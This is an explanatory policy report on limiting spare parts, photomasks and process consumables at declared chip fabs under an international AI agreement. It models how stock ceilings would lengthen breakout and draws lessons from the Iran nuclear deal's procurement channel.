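# Controls on spare parts, photomasks and process consumables for declared chip fabs

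## What does a chip factory use up after its machines are installed?

An international agreement on AI could include controls on spare parts, photomasks and process consumables. Under such an agreement, a state would report its chip factories, or fabs, and open them to monitoring. These declared fabs would keep making permitted chips, but they would receive parts and materials only at the rate this work needs and could hold only small reserves. A government that later left the agreement would have working factories but few supplies to run them. How much this would limit its chip production depends first on what a fab consumes, and on how quickly consumption rises when the fab makes more chips or different ones.

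A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. It builds the chips in layers, repeating roughly the same cycle of steps for each layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML is a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print each layer's pattern.

### One wafer through one cycle

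The cycle starts with deposition. A machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the whole wafer, often by letting gases react on the wafer's surface inside a vacuum chamber. The step uses up those gases. It also coats the chamber walls with the film, so the fab has to clean the chamber with other gases and replace its inner linings from time to time.

Next, a coating machine drips photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the spinning wafer. Much of it flies off the edge and is wasted. A fab cannot simply switch to another brand, because makers tune the chemistry with each customer, in many cases for one manufacturing process and one feature size, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explained in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* in early 2023.

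The wafer then enters the lithography machine, or scanner. The scanner uses light to project the image of a photomask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip design, onto one patch of the wafer after another. Its optics shrink the image, usually fourfold. Exposure consumes hardly any material, but it wears the machine, especially the light source, and more slowly ages the photomask and its pellicle, a thin transparent membrane that keeps particles off the plate.

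After exposure, the fab bakes the wafer and washes it with developer, a liquid that dissolves some of the photoresist and leaves the rest as a stencil. In the etching machine, reactive gases eat away the film wherever the stencil doesn't cover it. The gases also slowly erode the rings, electrodes and ceramic parts around the wafer. For some layers, the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. It then strips off the remaining photoresist and cleans the wafer with acids, solvents and very pure water. It often polishes the surface flat using slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive grains, and a pad that also wears down.

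Each cycle ends with measurement. Instruments that use light or electron beams check the width of the printed lines and how well the new layer lines up with the one beneath. These instruments consume almost nothing, but the scanner depends on them because software uses their readings to correct later exposures.

A real cycle adds extra protective films, bakes, cleans and inspections to this outline and can run to dozens of steps, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. The article also includes an estimate that one pass of lithography and etching uses about 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 15 litres of water per wafer.

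Chipmakers seldom publish the total number of cycles, but there are counts for the finest layers, which need extreme ultraviolet light. Samsung's 3-nanometre process has 20 such layers, and its 2-nanometre process was to have a number in the high twenties, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). (Names like "3-nanometre" label a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part of the chip.) The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned a similar number for its own 3-nanometre generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. Across the industry, machines with longer-wavelength light still make most layers, according to ASML. If that is also true of the most advanced chips, a chip with 20 extreme ultraviolet layers needs more than forty cycles in total. Forty cycles would use around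 1,000 kilowatt-hours and 600 litres of water per wafer for patterning alone.

### Materials, parts and masks

A fab's need for each type of input grows for different reasons. Process consumables, such as photoresist, gases, cleaning chemicals and slurry, go onto or over every wafer, so a fab that doubles its output uses roughly twice as much of them.

Spare parts replace components that wear out or break, and demand for them rises with the hours a machine runs. This demand is harder to predict than demand for chemicals because a pump or circuit board can fail on any day. One missing component can stop a machine even if the fab has every other spare.

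Photomasks are reusable, and a single mask exposes many thousands of wafers, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online textbook. Because a defect on a mask would appear on every chip printed with it, mask makers inspect each one closely and repair its flaws with focused beams. Each mask carries one layer of one design, so a fab with a full set for a phone processor cannot use it to print an AI chip. For a new design, the fab needs a new set, which a mask maker writes on mask blanks, the coated but unpatterned plates. Pellicles accompany the masks they protect.

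The three kinds of demand respond differently to a change in output. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. A fab with 10,000 wafer starts a month and a process with 20 extreme-ultraviolet layers needs 200,000 coats of photoresist a month for those layers. ASML rates its current standard machine for such layers at 220 wafers an hour, so the exposures take about 910 machine-hours, more than one scanner could provide in a month running nonstop. The fab also needs 20 masks for the layers, plus any duplicates. If it cut production to 1,000 wafers a month, it would need nine-tenths less photoresist and machine time but the same 20 masks.

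### Deep and extreme ultraviolet light

Advanced fabs print their finest layers with two types of scanner. A DUV immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light from a laser and keeps a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to resolve finer detail. An EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, and its photomask is also a mirror. Only ASML makes EUV scanners. The leading AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel depend on EUV processes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*, while DUV machines still print most of the core layers of the memory used with those chips.

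A formula, the Rayleigh criterion, sets the smallest feature that one exposure can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the feature, λ the wavelength, and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25. For an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35, the smallest possible width is about 36 nanometres. Each line and each gap must be at least that wide, so the lines must repeat at intervals of at least about 72 nanometres. According to SemiAnalysis's 2023 article, the tightest metal lines repeat every 40 nanometres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and every 28 on its 5-nanometre process. An EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 has a limit of about 10 nanometres, which is small enough to print either pattern in one exposure.

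A fab without EUV has to build such a layer in several rounds. The simplest method is to print and etch every other line, then print and etch the rest in the gaps. This doubles the cost of lithography and of many other tools in the process, according to SemiAnalysis. Another method, self-aligned double patterning, gets two lines from one exposure. The fab prints a line, deposits a film on both of its side walls and removes the original line, leaving the film on each side as two new lines. Repeating the process gives four lines. TSMC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, both reached the 7-nanometre generation with immersion scanners in this way.

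However, the side walls form long unbroken lines, so the fab needs further exposures with "cut" masks to divide them into circuits. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum studied images of an opened-up chip from SMIC's N+2 process, which does not use EUV. The contributor inferred that each of the two lowest metal layers took four exposures and four masks, one for double patterning and three for cuts. This is one person's reading of a teardown, but it fits Intel's published comparison of two ways to make a metal layer. SemiAnalysis reported that a single exposure on ASML's newest EUV scanner replaced a process with three exposures on the older type of EUV scanner and more than 40 steps in all. Most of the cost of an extra exposure comes from the deposition, etching and cleaning that go with it.

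If all 20 EUV layers in the earlier example took four immersion exposures each, the fab would need 800,000 coats of photoresist a month for those layers instead of 200,000, and 80 masks per design instead of 20. This is a high estimate, since looser layers need fewer exposures. A determined state could bear the extra cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling lithography costs on a 14-nanometre-class process would add about 19% to the cost of a wafer. Doubling the photoresist needed per wafer would matter far more under a fixed ration, because the fab could then make only half as many wafers.

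### Who keeps the machines running

Servicing means maintenance, repair, calibration and software support for an installed machine. Field service engineers employed by the machine's maker do much of it. ASML assigns its frontline engineers to one customer's fab and sends others around the world to handle breakdowns, installations and relocations, according to its *Become a customer support engineer*. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of coating, deposition and etching machines, also stations full-time staff at fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes these engineers as doing preventive maintenance, calibrating tools and replacing parts, including a DUV scanner's laser when it is exhausted. Subcontractors also do some of the servicing, as do the fab's own engineers, whom ASML trains at its centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

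The makers' engineers are based inside the fab partly because stoppages are expensive. A stopped scanner can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*. ASML has around 10,000 support staff working around the clock. It keeps spares close to the machines and meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. A fab with such a supplier has little commercial reason to stockpile its own spares.

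The other reason is knowledge. ASML collects performance data and best practices from the thousands of scanners it supports, and uses diagnostic software to predict faults before they stop a machine. An engineer on site can therefore draw on lessons from failures at other fabs, while a fab's own staff would have to work out the same problems alone. ASML also reports that it reuses 90% of the parts that come back from the field and its factory, so a fab that lost access to the company would lose its repair service as well as its supply of new parts.

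With this support, the machines last for decades. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 scanners, a model from the early 1990s, still run, and ASML plans to keep them running until at least 2035. Even though it made the machines, ASML has needed a special programme to do this, which has lasted about ten years so far, because suppliers had stopped making old components and experienced engineers were retiring. It has had to redesign critical electronics and reverse-engineer some of its own technology.

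Company accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue comes from the upkeep of installed machines. ASML earned 25% of its 2025 sales, €8.2 billion of €32.7 billion, from service and "field options", according to its *Financial performance*. Tokyo Electron's equivalent division took in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith's earnings summary. That is about 26% of the ¥2,443.5 billion in total sales given in Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The share is higher at Lam Research, the American company that leads in etching machines. Customer support brought in $2.47 billion of its $6.72 billion in revenue in the quarter to June 2026 (Lam Research, 2026). Over four quarters, including the two that Lam Research reported for the second half of 2025, the share was 36%.

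All three figures include things other than upkeep, and none isolates spare parts. ASML's field options are upgrades, and a large batch of EUV upgrades raised the 2025 total. Tokyo Electron's figure includes used equipment and modifications along with parts and service, as managers explained on the *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, and Lam's includes new machines of older types. The figures also omit what fabs buy from independent parts vendors and what they pay their own maintenance crews, so the cost of upkeep could be higher or lower than these totals.

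The table groups the main inputs by what drives demand for them. A few fit more than one category, such as the pellicle, which belongs to one mask but also degrades with exposure.

| Input | What it does | Demand follows |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Records the pattern on the wafer | Wafers, once per exposure |
| Developer, acids, solvents, pure water | Dissolve photoresist and clean the wafer | Wafers |
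| Deposition and etching gases | Build up films and cut the pattern into them | Wafers |
| Polishing slurry | Flattens the surface between layers | Wafers |
| Polishing pads | Press the slurry against the wafer | Machine-hours |
| Chamber linings, rings and electrodes | Contain the reaction and shield the machine | Machine-hours |
| Light-source parts | Produce the scanner's DUV or EUV light | Machine-hours |
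| Pumps, motors, sensors, circuit boards | Hold the vacuum, move the wafer, control the machine | Machine-hours, with random failures |
| Servicing and software support | Keep the machine running and in calibration | Machine-hours |
| Photomasks and mask blanks | Carry the pattern, one plate per exposure step | Designs |
| Pellicles | Keep particles off the photomask | Designs, plus wear from exposure |

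## How would limits on supplies lengthen breakout?

The practice of declaring sites and opening them to inspectors comes from nuclear arms control. States report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check these reports, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An early version of this system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Secret fabs are a smaller worry for now, because Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a hidden fab for the most advanced AI chips too large and complex to be feasible today.

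A state breaks out when it leaves or violates an agreement and makes chips of forbidden types or in forbidden quantities. Breakout time is how long this takes. A declared fab shortens breakout time even if the state has obeyed every rule, because the state already has working machines, trained engineers and a tested process on the day it leaves. Inspectors can report that forbidden production has started, but they can't stop it.

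*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts this risk in its draft treaty. The paper estimates that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The treaty nevertheless lets fabs keep running, to preserve the benefits of permitted AI, and relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Limits on supplies are a middle course, in which a fab runs normally only while deliveries continue.

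The value of a delay depends on how fast other states can respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two powers, one six months behind the other. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a state that secretly resumed development would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's example, the lagging power would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. In month 19, the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the gains from cooperation can cover.

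These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a ration could slow the growth of computing power while the agreement lasts and slow chip production after a state leaves. It would not affect the chips that the state already owns.

### What existing proposals cover

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new international inspectorate would monitor AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production" to follow every new chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Transfers of equipment for making AI chips would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, even when buyer and seller both belonged to the agreement. The council would consider the risk that the receiving state might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. The rule for finished chips is looser because they are useful for only a few years, whereas a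 fab can go on making more.

The council could also cap the annual production of AI chips. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build up capacity or stocks for a rapid breakout.

This comes closer to a control on supplies than any of the other proposals, but it is still far from being one. Scher and colleagues give only one example of a key input, the EUV lithography machine. They leave the definitions to an annex they have not written, so it is unclear whether a replacement laser or a bottle of photoresist would count as equipment. Article VI also lets members trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips. This is a serious gap for spare parts, because a part ordered for a scanner that prints phone processors will fit the same model of scanner on an AI chip line.

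Other proposals cover the subject in even less detail. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give it one sentence in a long list of interventions, suggesting restrictions on equipment and materials for advanced chips, such as EUV machines and silicon wafers. They rate the technological readiness of this idea as medium, meaning that it needs significant work before it is ready to use. Inspecting fabs to enforce a production limit gets the same rating, while verifiably shutting a fab down gets a high one. That seems right, since it is much easier to confirm that a fab is idle than to confirm that a running fab makes only what is allowed.

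*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a little more detail on how tracking could work. Firms would keep a chain of custody, a record of each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track important items, from raw materials to clean-room components. Scher and Thiergart think this tracking could be feasible within one to three years, but they doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work.

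They also suggest shared export controls, under which exporters of AI chips and major components would need a licence from an international authority to sell to listed countries. They warn that it looks difficult to make such an arrangement survive one country's later decision to break it, which is the case that matters for breakout.

Customs records could also help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for imports of critical hardware or raw materials that far exceed the known needs of declared facilities. It also suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. The fab's supplies could limit its output to much less than that.

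Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including several of these. Two contained both export controls on fab equipment and production caps, and the other six contained neither. None of the papers discussed here specifies how many spare parts a fab may hold, who should approve a new photomask, or how much photoresist a given output justifies.

### What a supply clause would need

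A clause that did specify these things would start with a list of controlled items, which would have to be short because no international body could license every part and chemical. A single EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and a shortage of one input can halt production, according to OECD work cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The best candidates are items that a fab uses up quickly and that only a few foreign firms can make, such as a photoresist tuned to one process rather than a common acid.

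Each state would then declare its inventories of the listed items, including stock held by distributors. Scher and colleagues ask for a similar register of AI chips, listing types, quantities, locations and serial numbers and updated at least every 90 days. A register of fab supplies could also use serial numbers for lasers and circuit boards, but it would need volumes, batch numbers and expiry dates for liquids and gases.

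A stock ceiling would limit the reserve a fab may hold, most simply in months of use. The definition has to include the rate of use, because three months' supply for a fab making 10,000 wafers a month lasts only six weeks if the fab doubles its output. There should also be a national ceiling, because if four fabs of equal size each held three months' supply of the same part, a government could close three of them and give the fourth a year's supply.

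Low ceilings on stocks make it more likely that a single missing component will stop a machine. An agreement could place an emergency reserve in another country, close enough for quick delivery but outside the control of the fab's government. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option of placing AI infrastructure itself abroad, where other states could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

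Resupply would have to match measured use. A procurement channel, a body that approves each purchase before shipment, could enforce this. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created one for nuclear-related goods. For photoresist, the channel could calculate how much a fab needs from its wafer starts and the number of coats per wafer. If a fab that needed 200,000 coats a month claimed 220,000 and hid the excess, it would gain an extra month's supply every ten months. For photomasks, the channel would compare each new set with a list of permitted chips.

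To get a spare part, the fab would first hand over the worn one. This would confirm that the old part had failed and keep the fab from secretly repairing it for later use. Scher and colleagues apply the same logic to broken AI chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. ASML already takes back many used machine parts and reuses most of them.

Lastly, suppliers would cut off deliveries, repairs and software support when a state withdraws or expels inspectors. The cut-off clause has to specify the start date. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the state must give up its advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable it. The cut-off therefore matters only if the state refuses, because a state that complied would have no advanced fabs left to supply.

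Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. Supplies could end when the state gives notice or when the notice expires. Ending them when the state gives notice would be safer, but it would also heavily penalise the state for using its legal right to leave, since its factories making ordinary chips would begin to run short. Some governments might refuse to sign on those terms.

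### How much output a ceiling prevents

The effect of a stock ceiling can be estimated with a simple formula. Suppose that on the day deliveries stop, a fab has enough of one input for S months of full production. Domestic suppliers can provide a share d of what it needs. Over the next T months, the fab can use its stock, S, and whatever the domestic suppliers make, d × T. It also cannot produce more than T months' worth of wafers in T months. Its output, in months of full production, is therefore at most

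min(T, S + dT)

With unlimited supplies, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could start 480,000 in 24 months. If it instead relied on a 12-month stock and domestic suppliers that cover 30% of its needs, it would have enough for 12 + 7.2 = 19.2 months of full production, or 384,000 wafers. With a three-month stock, it would have enough for 10.2 months, or 204,000 wafers. Cutting the stock from 12 months to three would therefore reduce output by 180,000 wafers, or 47%.

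Over the two years, the fab loses output only after its stock runs out. Domestic suppliers provide 30% of what it needs at full speed, so it draws down its stock by 0.7 months' worth each month. A three-month stock therefore lasts 4.3 months, and a 12-month stock lasts about 17. After that, the fab can start only 6,000 wafers a month.

A ceiling on stocks lengthens large breakouts much more than small ones. If a government wants 200,000 wafers, the fab needs ten months at full speed. A 12-month stock would last that long, but with a three-month stock the fab would need more than 23 months. If the government wants only 80,000 wafers, the fab can start them all in four months under either ceiling.

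Even 80,000 wafers would yield a great many chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the number of AI chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. Assuming for illustration that each wafer yields 30 working AI chips, 100,000 chips would take about 3,300 wafers. The fab could start that many wafers in five days, and no realistic stock ceiling would prevent it.

A ceiling can limit a large build-up. On the same assumption, the lower ceiling would hold two years' output to about 6 million chips instead of 11.5 million. For comparison, there are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

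The calculation counts wafers when they enter production, but finished chips can come out up to six months later. This lag gives other states extra time if the fab has to start from bare wafers. If the fab was already making permitted AI chips when deliveries stopped, though, it would have several months' worth of partly finished ones in the line. Completing them would take less material than starting new ones, so actual output could be higher than calculated.

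### Several inputs at once

A fab needs all its inputs together, so the one that allows the least production sets the limit. Suppose a fab has three months' worth of photoresist and domestic suppliers can cover 30% of demand. The figures are six months and 50% for spare parts, and two months and 90% for gases. Over 24 months, the photoresist is enough for 10.2 months of full production, the parts for 18 and the gases for 23.6. The fab can therefore make only 10.2 months' worth of wafers, and a larger stock of gases would not raise that.

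A clause that covered several inputs, each hard to replace for a different reason, would be more robust than a strict control on one. A single control could be enough in principle, but a government planning to leave would put its money and best chemists into replacing that input. In this example, once domestic suppliers could make all the photoresist, spare parts would become the limit and output would rise from 10.2 to 18 months' worth.

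Photomasks don't fit the formula well because they are reusable and each set prints only one design. Controlling masks therefore delays the start of production. If a new set took three months to make, the fab in the main example would lose its first three months. It could still start 204,000 wafers over two years, because it would save its photoresist during the delay and then run at full speed for longer. The two controls complement each other because mask controls delay the first forbidden chips, which a stock ceiling cannot do, and consumables controls limit the total.

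### When the ceiling stops working

The benefit of a low ceiling depends heavily on domestic supply. The table repeats the main example for different values of d.

| Share of need met by domestic suppliers | Wafers in 24 months, 12-month stock | Wafers in 24 months, 3-month stock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240,000 | 60,000 | 75% |
| 30% | 384,000 | 204,000 | 47% |
| 50% | 480,000 | 300,000 | 38% |
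| 70% | 480,000 | 396,000 | 18% |
| 90% | 480,000 | 480,000 | 0% |

The lower ceiling prevents 180,000 wafers at any domestic share up to 50%, although these make up a smaller part of the total as the share rises. Above 50%, a fab with a 12-month stock can run at full capacity for the whole two years, so the number of wafers prevented falls, reaching zero at 87.5%.

A ceiling that works well when states sign an agreement could therefore be almost useless a decade later. Governments also have a reason to raise the domestic share, since every increase makes them less vulnerable to a cut-off. China is already trying to do this for chipmaking tools, and its fabs have been told to get half of them from domestic makers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances the fabrication of AI chips,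 but a firm that learned to copy an existing photoresist might not break that rule.

Imports that continue after the cut-off have the same effect as domestic supply. If smugglers or an uncooperative supplier state met another 20% of its needs, the fab with a three-month stock could start 300,000 wafers instead of 204,000. If they met 37.5%, it could start 384,000, the same number as with a 12-month stock and no imports. If imports met the remaining 70%, the size of the stock would make no difference.

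A long notice period can weaken supply limits in a similar way. Suppose the state gives 12 months' notice, deliveries continue until the notice expires, and the fab runs at full capacity throughout. The fab would start 240,000 wafers in the first year and, with a three-month stock and 30% domestic supply, another 132,000 in the second. The total, 372,000, is again close to what a 12-month stock would have allowed. With four months' notice, the total would be 260,000. Inspectors would still be watching production during the notice period, but the chips would already be in the country when the state left.

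Stopping deliveries is easier when only a few firms make the listed items. Barnett similarly argues that tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories and suppliers are involved, and that it would become harder if the supply chain spread. But all the governments that host makers of the listed items would have to enforce the cut-off, perhaps for years and at a cost to their own companies.

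The cut-off would also affect an agreement's members unequally. If the United States withdrew, Lam Research and other American toolmakers could go on supplying American fabs, although those fabs would still need Dutch scanners and Japanese coating machines. A Chinese fab built around foreign machines would lose support for most of its production line at once. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that the clause would restrain China much more than the United States.

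## How did the Iran nuclear deal control purchases, and what carries over?

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The other parties to the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and includes its text.

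Iran still had to import equipment for its permitted nuclear sites and for ordinary industry. Some of it could also have equipped a secret uranium enrichment site, or been stockpiled for rapid expansion if the deal collapsed. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), a critique updated the following year, argued that an effective procurement channel would guard against both. A supply clause for fabs would try to prevent a similar stockpile.

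### One purchase through the channel

A typical case would have been a German company wanting to sell a machine tool to an Iranian carmaker. According to Albright and Stricker, about two-thirds of the first 16 proposals, up to mid-June 2017, came from Germany, and six named the car industry as the user. Precise machine tools are dual-use goods because they can make both engine parts and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

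The company must apply through the German government, which sends a proposal to the Security Council, according to the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017). The proposal describes the tool, names the seller and the buyer, and gives the address where the buyer will use it. It also needs an end-use certificate, a signed statement of what the item is for. Iran's industry ministry signs the certificate for a carmaker, and its atomic energy organisation signs for a nuclear site. If the quantity changes during the review, Germany may have to apply again.

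The Council passes the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, whose members are China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An EU official coordinates the group but has no vote. Under the JCPOA's *Annex IV*, each member has 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any member can ask for another ten. Silence counts as approval, but a single rejection blocks the sale. Two members can then refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, the deal's governing body, which has ten working days to decide. The commission also decides by consensus, so the state that objected can block the sale again.

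One state can stop a sale in the working group. But once a favourable recommendation reaches the Security Council, it stands unless the Council adopts a resolution against it within five working days, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. The time limits allow a total of up to eight weeks for an ordinary purchase and ten for one that goes to the Joint Commission.

If the Council approved the sale, it issued a letter that could travel with the machine. Iran then had to let the exporting state check how the buyer used the machine. For goods made specifically for nuclear use, Iran had to give access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The channel also covered services, and one proposal could include both a machine and its maintenance. A channel for fabs would need the same scope, because fabs rely heavily on their suppliers' engineers.

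Some sensitive trade could legally bypass this review. Suppliers only had to notify the UN about goods for converting Fordow, an underground enrichment site, and for rebuilding the Arak reactor. Russia was responsible for the work at Fordow and China for Arak. Albright and Stricker reported that Russia, with Chinese help, had led the effort to exempt both projects.

### A channel with few customers

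Many officials expected a large number of applications, according to the Washington Institute's 2018 analysis, *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. The channel received six in its first year and 37 by June 2018. By December 2023 the total had reached only 52, from five states, according to the *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023), written by the diplomat who oversaw the resolution for the Council. The Council had approved 37 of the 52 and rejected five, and states had withdrawn the other ten. Decisions took an average of 50 calendar days.

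Use of the channel was growing until the United States left the deal in May 2018. States submitted 21 proposals in the year to June 2018, but only 15 in the next five and a half years. The working group still met five times in the six months to late May 2025, although it had no proposals under review in that period, bringing its total to 99 meetings, according to the Joint Commission (2025).

The Council approved 88% of the proposals it decided on, so refusals can't explain the low numbers. The Washington Institute blamed banks, which were reluctant to finance trade with Iran, and exporters who may not have known about the channel. Iranian buyers had also spent three decades building networks to evade sanctions and apparently kept using them. Rival governments could agree on individual purchases, but the channel handled too few to show much about how they would cope with a constant stream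 of orders.

### Criticisms and replies

Albright and Stricker complained that the channel worked too fast, although its average wait of seven weeks is slow for a company with a customer waiting. Officials told them that each government agency typically had between one and five days to study a proposal, which was too little to trace an Iranian buyer's links to the military. They wanted several more weeks for reviews, and automatic rejection of any sale that investigators had not had time to check. The existing rules partly addressed this, since a state could resubmit a rejected proposal, which gave investigators a second review period.

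Checks after delivery were another weak point. By mid-2017, Albright and Stricker knew of no reported case of an exporting state visiting Iran to check how a buyer was using its goods. Exporting states also have little incentive to look for misuse of goods their own companies sold. Albright and Stricker proposed letting any member of the working group inspect dual-use goods.

The most serious criticism was that Iran could buy goods elsewhere. By late 2016 the UN Secretary-General had received no reports of nuclear-related goods going to Iran in breach of the rules (United Nations, 2016). In April 2018, however, the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods between May 2016 and December 2017. They included tungsten, capacitors and a mass spectrometer, according to the Washington Institute. The United States also reported that Iran had illicitly obtained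 carbon fibre and aluminium alloys. The lack of reports in 2016 was therefore partly due to slow reporting.

The rules made this kind of evasion easier by requiring the exporting state, not Iran, to seek approval. Iran had insisted on this in the negotiations. Iran could ask foreign suppliers for controlled goods without telling the working group, and some of those suppliers were in countries that barely enforced export controls. Albright and Stricker wanted Iran to report every such request. They also pointed out that there was no mechanism to make Iran return goods it had obtained illegally.

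The states that stayed in the deal defended the procurement channel in 2025 as a way to build confidence while allowing trade. Even the Washington Institute thought it had some value, and suggested that the United States exempt a few useful transactions from its sanctions. A legal channel also makes violations easier to prove, an advantage that would carry over to fabs. If inspectors find a listed item without the required approval, they have evidence of a breach and don't have to show what the buyer planned to do with it.

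### How the channel ended

Resolution 2231 had a ten-year term ending on 18 October 2025. On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was failing to meet its commitments. This triggered snapback, a 30-day procedure after which the UN's earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure the sanctions returned, but not to prevent their return.

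The Council adopted no such resolution, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored from 27 September. The paragraphs that had set up the procurement channel lapsed with snapback. China, Iran and Russia called the procedure invalid and held that the whole resolution had expired on 18 October, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Either way, the channel no longer existed after 18 October.

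In June 2026, the Security Council's permanent members still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In September, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had gone a year without members because the proposed members were never approved. By October, the United States was seeking a new monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Snapback had protected the sanctions from a veto, but it could not make Russia and China apply them or cooperate in monitoring them.

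### Replacing failed centrifuges

The deal's closest match to a spare-parts rule is in Annex I, which limited Iran's own nuclear activities. For ten years Iran could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, all of them basic IR-1 models. It had to store its surplus machines in a hall there, under continuous IAEA monitoring.

When an installed centrifuge failed, Iran could replace it with one of the same type from storage once the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Iran could not build new IR-1s until the stock in storage had fallen to 500. After that, it could build them only to keep the stock at 500, and no faster than the average monthly failure rate.

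Suppose 50 centrifuges failed in an average month, about 1% of the total. A reserve of 500 would cover ten months of failures, and Iran could build up to 50 machines a month to maintain it. If Iran broke the deal and installed the whole reserve as extra capacity, it would have only about 10% more machines at Natanz. Spare parts for a fab carry even less of this risk, because a spare laser keeps a scanner running longer but can't add another scanner. A limit on lasers therefore only has to control how long the fab can run.

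Linking replacements to failures gives a government a reason to exaggerate failures, run its machines too hard or break a few on purpose to justify a larger allowance. Inspecting each failed machine makes false claims harder, and the fixed ceiling of 500 limits what a government can gain from them. For fabs, handing over worn parts would make false claims harder, and a stock ceiling would limit the gain if it did not rise with the failure rate.

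Because Iran made its own centrifuges, the nuclear deal could not rely on import controls alone. Iran had to declare all its rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge components, and let inspectors count and number them for 20 years. It also had to declare the equipment that made these components and allow continuous monitoring of it. For fabs, the equivalent would be inspections at domestic makers of photoresist and scanner parts. Without them, a government could build up a second stock that would never appear in import records.

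The deal's fuel rules offer a model for consumables. If Iran could not find a commercial supplier of fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, the other parties to the deal would provide uranium in lots of no more than about 5 kilograms. Iran would receive each new lot only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had processed the previous one into reactor fuel or into targets, which reactors irradiate to make isotopes. Suppliers could deliver photoresist the same way, two weeks' worth at a time, with each delivery depending on measured use of the last, and governments would not need to approve every bottle.

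Both rules would be harder to apply in a fab. The stored centrifuges came in a few standard types, but a scanner's parts are far more varied. Inspectors can still measure uranium after it has become fuel, but they would have to work out a fab's photoresist use from its production records.

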